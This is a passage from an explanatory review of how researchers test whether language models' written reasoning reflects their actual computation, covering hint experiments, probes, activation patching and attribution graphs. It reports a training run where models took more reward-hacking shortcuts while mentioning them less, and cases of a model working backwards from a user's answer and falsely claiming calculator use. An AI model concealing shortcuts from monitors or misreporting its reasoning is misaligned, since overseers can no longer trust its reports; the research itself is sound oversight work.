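A high score is meant to show that the answer depends on the written steps, but among right answers, solutions that people considered faithful averaged 0.23 and unfaithful ones 0.41. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can really solve the problem can still reach the answer when a step is missing, while a rationalisation fails without it. These scores were available for only two of the four models.

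All of these results depend on labels from people who couldn't see the computation either. The 107 cases are right answers whose reasoning looked like rationalisation to a reader. Fluent derivations prompted by a hint, like Llama's, could easily be among the 682. The judge may therefore have scored 0.83 partly because it responds to the same signs in the text as people do.

### Shortcuts that disappear from the text

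Training can make the written reasoning less informative. In October 2026 Google published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) alongside a new model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the model's safety card, which describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the written reasoning itself. Google looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly.

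During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run where training had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the text probably caused the drop in mentions. A tester who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

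Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. The institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

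These times measure the problems' difficulty, not how long the model took. The model may still use its working when it writes some. But on a problem it could solve without working, correct steps are weaker evidence of how it reached the answer, and a mistake in them is weaker evidence that the answer came from flawed reasoning.

### Whether flawed steps matter if the answer is right

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters. Quanta Magazine interviewed several of them, including Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI.

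Kambhampati thinks the written steps are closer to "mumblings" than to a record of reasoning, and that they help by making useful text more likely to follow. He suspects that models mostly do approximate retrieval, his term for something between matching patterns and reasoning. In 2025 his group replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not drop. Models trained only on correct steps still sometimes wrote invalid ones before correct solutions.

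Other experiments fit this view. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace readable steps. A 2025 study of openly available reasoning models found that 30% to 60% of their steps barely affected the answers to mathematics questions, and that cutting half of them reduced accuracy only slightly.

Bubeck rejects much of the critical research. He says that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and that it is more productive to focus on what models can do than on the supposed reasons they can do it. His main example is the unit distance problem, a well-known mathematical problem that was open until an OpenAI model solved it in May 2026. He also attributes a much-discussed failure that Apple researchers reported in 2025 to a quirk in the training of older models, and says it doesn't affect GPT-5.5 or later models.

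Neither side's evidence settles how the strongest models work. The experiments with irrelevant steps show that a model can do well without meaningful ones, but not that models never use the meaning of what they write. A step that can be cut without harm may be a check or a repetition, and in Angdembay and colleagues' data, the faithful solutions held up best when a step was removed. The researchers who spoke to Quanta agreed that results from smaller models may not carry over to the latest ones. Bubeck invites people to read the reasoning behind the unit distance proof, but OpenAI released a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model, and readers can't use it to judge how faithful the original text was.

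Much of the disagreement depends on what the model is asked to produce. Mathematicians can check a proof, so Bubeck's indifference to how the model found it is reasonable. A bare answer comes without justification, so anyone who can't check it has to trust the procedure that produced it, and a procedure that worked on earlier questions may fail on the next one. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute makes this point, saying that people need right answers for the right reasons to trust these systems, and not only in fields where the results are easy to verify.

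Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, says a system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, a requirement that doesn't depend on how anyone defines reasoning. A tester can check much of this by altering the questions, even if the system's written steps are incoherent.

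## Inspecting the model's internal computation

Testing a model with altered questions can show that its procedure fails, but the tester still has to infer what the procedure was. Researchers who can record the model's activations can study the computation more directly. Adding small numbers is a good place to start because researchers can test every sum.

### Probes, patches and graphs

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many questions and record its activations at one point in the computation. They label each recording, for example by whether the answer was right, and train a small classifier to predict the label. If the classifier also predicts the label on new questions, the activations contain information about it. But the model may not use that information, so a probe is evidence only of correlation.

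Activation patching tests whether a component of the model affects its answer. Researchers run the model on "21 + 17 =" and save the component's output. They then run the model on "226 − 68 =" and replace the same component's output with the saved one. If the answer shifts from 158 towards 38, this is causal evidence that the component affects the answer, but it doesn't show what the component computes.

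An attribution graph maps the influences that led to a single word of output. Individual neurons often take part in many unrelated tasks, so researchers first train a replacement model, which imitates the original with units that are easier to interpret, called features. One feature might respond to numbers ending in 9. The researchers then trace which features strengthened or weakened which others. Because the graph describes the replacement, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it causally by suppressing or swapping features in the original and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

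### Adding with many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used patching to study how four models did arithmetic with numbers up to 300. They focused on Llama3-8B, which got 97% of additions right. To find the important parts of the model, they used only questions it had answered correctly, so the results describe how it reached right answers.

They measured the effect of each patch as

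E = ½ [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

Here r is the right answer and r′ is the answer to the other question. P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the patch. If a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03, then E = ½(2 + 0.5) = 1.25.

A few parts of the model copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, where later layers produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron is active when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a number's last digit or to its remainder after division by 5. Each neuron adds a little to the right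 answer's score, and together they usually make that score the highest.

To test whether the rules mattered, the researchers silenced all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on the questions covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on other questions. The paper concludes that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" instead of a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

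The experiments are good evidence that the partial rules affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the method is unsound. A neuron that responds when the result is between 150 and 180 must already have information about the approximate result, so it could be part of a valid calculation. The matching was also loose, because a neuron counted as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the questions that activated the neuron most.

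Llama3-8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single unit, and the researchers point out that models that read one digit at a time might add differently. Smaller specialised models are easier to understand fully. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a model to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithms it used. They then copied it into a larger model, which reused the copied parts when it learned to subtract.

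### An estimate and a last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in 2024. For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths that together gave 95. One estimated the total, as features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit, as features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

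When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But the graph for this answer showed the same features as before. The explanation was therefore unfaithful, even though the method it described is sound and gives the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

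The researchers found the feature for 6 + 9 active in texts with no written sum. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the right year, 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature therefore helps to determine the last digit and does more than store the answer to one sum.

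### Unsound or only unfamiliar

An estimate and a last digit can be enough to determine a sum. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the true sum is the nearest number with the right last digit. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the sum is 95, which is 3 away, because 85 is 7 away. Few people are taught to add this way, but the method is sound when the estimate is close enough.

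A tester can judge a mechanism like this by checking whether it gives right answers across the whole range of problems and, if not, whether it fails on the problems where its parts would lead the tester to expect errors. The first check needs only the model's answers. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and Lindsey and colleagues already used all of them to chart what each feature responds to.

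The second check needs carefully chosen sums. If the estimate for 36 + 59 were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. A pupil who forgot to carry would also answer 85, so that answer wouldn't show which method was used. The sum 31 + 54 works better because it requires no carrying, so forgetting to carry can't cause a mistake. An estimate of 79 would still produce 75 instead of the correct 85.

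A method that is sound for small sums may be unsound for large ones, unless the model applies it piece by piece. For six-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be within 5 of a total that could exceed a million.

Llama3-8B does well on the first check, but its 97% accuracy implies about 2,700 wrong answers among the 90,601 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions that the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons supported the right answer slightly less in total. This suggests that the failures come from weaknesses in the partial rules. However, a slight difference in averages doesn't predict which sums will fail, so the second check is incomplete.

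Some answers come from a sound procedure and a shortcut at the same time. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A graph of its computation showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step path could determine the answer. The shortcut also contributed, so the original answer is hard to label as either sound or flawed.

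### Steps worked backwards from a suggested answer

The same paper has a clearer case of unsound reasoning. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which makes the answer 4. The graph showed that the model had obtained 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5.

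Two tests supported this account. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps led to those answers. On a similar question with √0.64, which the model can calculate, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

A method like this can reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. If a question asked for five times cos(23423) to the nearest whole number, with the angle in radians, 4 would be correct, because the cosine is about 0.755 and five times that is about 3.78. A marker would give the model full credit, even though the model would have justified a wrong suggestion just as readily.

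Changing the suggested answer, as in the hint experiments, exposes the problem without access to the model's activations. The graph adds an explanation of how the suggestion produced a particular step. It doesn't explain why the model used the suggestion, because the method takes as given which earlier words the model attends to. Lindsey and colleagues chose this example with a clear idea of what they would find, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on an unknown flaw.

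In a third example, with no suggested answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the model was probably guessing. But the researchers could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

### Probes that detect arithmetic errors

Drawing a graph for every answer would be slow, but a trained probe can check thousands quickly. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained and tested probes on 800 three-digit additions by Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They recorded the model's activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the answer, and kept 30% of the questions for testing.

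A straight-line fit could not read the first digit of the answer from the activations. Probes that arranged the digits in a circle, like the numbers on a clock face, did much better. Such a probe calculates two weighted sums of the activations, u and v, and converts the angle they define into a digit:

digit = 10θ / 2π, where θ = atan2(u, v)

In the last few layers, these probes were about 92% accurate at predicting the first digit the model would write. Other probes identified the correct first digit more than 90% of the time, even though the model got half of these questions wrong.

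The researchers combined the two kinds of information to predict whether the first digit would be right. Their predictions were over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for always giving the same verdict. Probes trained on addition steps within word problems were 80% to 90% accurate on 685 such steps, and probes trained only on bare sums were almost as accurate, at about 85%. The model had to write each step as an equation in a fixed format, which made it easy to find the right place to probe.

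Detecting errors was easier than fixing them. In a test on the word-problem steps, a probe flagged 178 errors and wrongly flagged 22 correct steps. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 21 of the 178 errors.

These probes would count a lucky guess as a success, because it gets the same label as an answer the model worked out. For example, the study of small models' carrying errors suggested that a model may have to guess the first digit when the tens digits add up to 9.

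### Probes on longer reasoning

Results are less impressive when models reason at length. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (October 2026), Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tested probes on solutions to hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and signs of backtracking, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's gain over this classifier was below 0.05 for both models, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for showing that the probe used information from the activations.

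They also tried to find where incorrect solutions went wrong. They cut each solution off at various points and had the model continue from each one, usually at least eight times. The share of continuations that reached the right answer estimates the model's chance of recovering from that point. In some solutions, this share fell to 10% or less after a particular step and never rose above 10% again.

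The correctness probe for the larger model gave 81% of these solutions at least a 50% chance of being right. The 50% cut-off partly explains this high miss rate, since most solutions were correct and even a well-calibrated probe would tend to give scores above it. But probes trained to help locate the damaging step also did poorly, and none of them alone beat a simple rule that predicted a late step from the solution's length.

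*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, November 2026) combined probes with patching. LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from 25 tasks, once with written reasoning and once without. Mehrafarin and Konstas patched internal states from the written reasoning, one at a time, into the run without reasoning. On average, 17% of the states from LLaMA and 28% from Qwen led to the right answer.

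Probes could predict which states would do this. On questions not used in their training, their average AUC was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen, where chance is 0.5. On other tasks of the same type, the averages fell to 0.71 and 0.67.

The patching shows that these states can cause a right answer, but not that the reasoning behind them was sound. A state from late in the written reasoning might carry an answer the model had already reached by guessing or recall. On a yes-or-no question, a patch could also produce the right answer by chance.

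The researchers then used the successful and failed states for each question to build a direction, and turned the model's internal state towards it. This raised LLaMA's accuracy from 46% to 85% when it was asked for just the answer. Asking it to reason step by step gave 69%. With its internal state turned, the model still wrote a few short steps when a question needed them, but on average it produced about a tenth as much text as with step-by-step reasoning. However, the researchers needed the answer key to know which states were successful, so the 85% isn't a fair measure of how well the model solves new questions. When they averaged the directions across a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

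The forum post *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer* tracked which answers Gemma 4 12B favoured while reasoning about 1,198 questions. On 14.9% of them, the model favoured the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. The post's probes for detecting these cases were not very accurate. According to the post, the model may also have guessed the right answer, and the labels don't distinguish a guess from knowledge.

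### Right answers with different labels

All four studies base their labels on whether some answer was right. Probes trained on such labels learn to predict correctness, which is not the same as soundness. Suppose the activations reveal that a model is using a sound procedure with probability p. As before, let c be the chance that a sound procedure gives the right answer and g the chance that an unsound one does. An ideal correctness probe would then give a score of

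pc + (1 − p)g = g + p(c − g)

If the unsound procedure is a blind guess among four options, with c = 0.95 and g = 0.25, the score ranges from 0.25 to 0.95, so a low score for a right answer would suggest luck. But if the unsound procedure is a wrong rule that gives the right answer as often as the sound one on the training questions, c − g is zero and the score is the same for both. A correctness probe might therefore help find lucky guesses, but not wrong rules that reliably give right answers.

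To detect right answers reached by flawed reasoning, researchers need a set of right answers labelled by whether the reasoning is sound. If the set also includes wrong answers, a probe could score well just by recognising those. A detector of unfaithful reasoning could do this on Angdembay and colleagues' data, which pool right and wrong answers.

Researchers could train a probe on the 859 solutions with correct answers that people graded for Mang and colleagues. Versions of Qwen3-4B wrote the solutions, so anyone with those versions could run the text through them and record the activations. The probe could then learn to separate the 304 solutions that the graders considered flawed from the rest. But the graders' labels describe only the written reasoning, and the graders were strict. The probe would also have to outperform a classifier given only the text, or reading the activations would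 add nothing.

Planted hints could provide labels that don't depend on how the reasoning looks. Researchers could give the model questions with hints towards the right answer, then train a probe on its internal activations to distinguish the questions it gets right only with the hint from those it also gets right without it. They would record all the activations with a hint present, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting one. They would need to match the two groups for difficulty and check that the hint hadn't led the model to a valid derivation. They should also test the probe on other kinds of flaw, since one trained on hints might not detect when the model uses a wrong rule for subtraction.

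### Access, coverage and cost

These methods require access to a model's activations, which companies usually don't give to outside testers. Anthropic's researchers could examine Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic made it. The four probe studies mainly used openly available models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and the strongest models may compute their answers differently.

Even with full access to a model, the graphs of its computation are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of their published examples are successes. In one less clear case, the model had to choose a question to ask a man with worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles. It chose to ask about chest pain, which is a good way to distinguish two possible heart conditions, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it chose the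 question for that reason.

Finding no flaw with the method is therefore only weak evidence of sound reasoning. Suppose a model reaches 20% of its right answers by flawed reasoning, and the method detects a quarter of these with no false alarms. A right answer that passes the check still has about a 16% chance of having been reached by flawed reasoning.

Checking a single answer can also take a long time. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and more to test it. Each graph explains only one word or word fragment, and a long solution may contain thousands, so the researcher has to choose which ones to examine.
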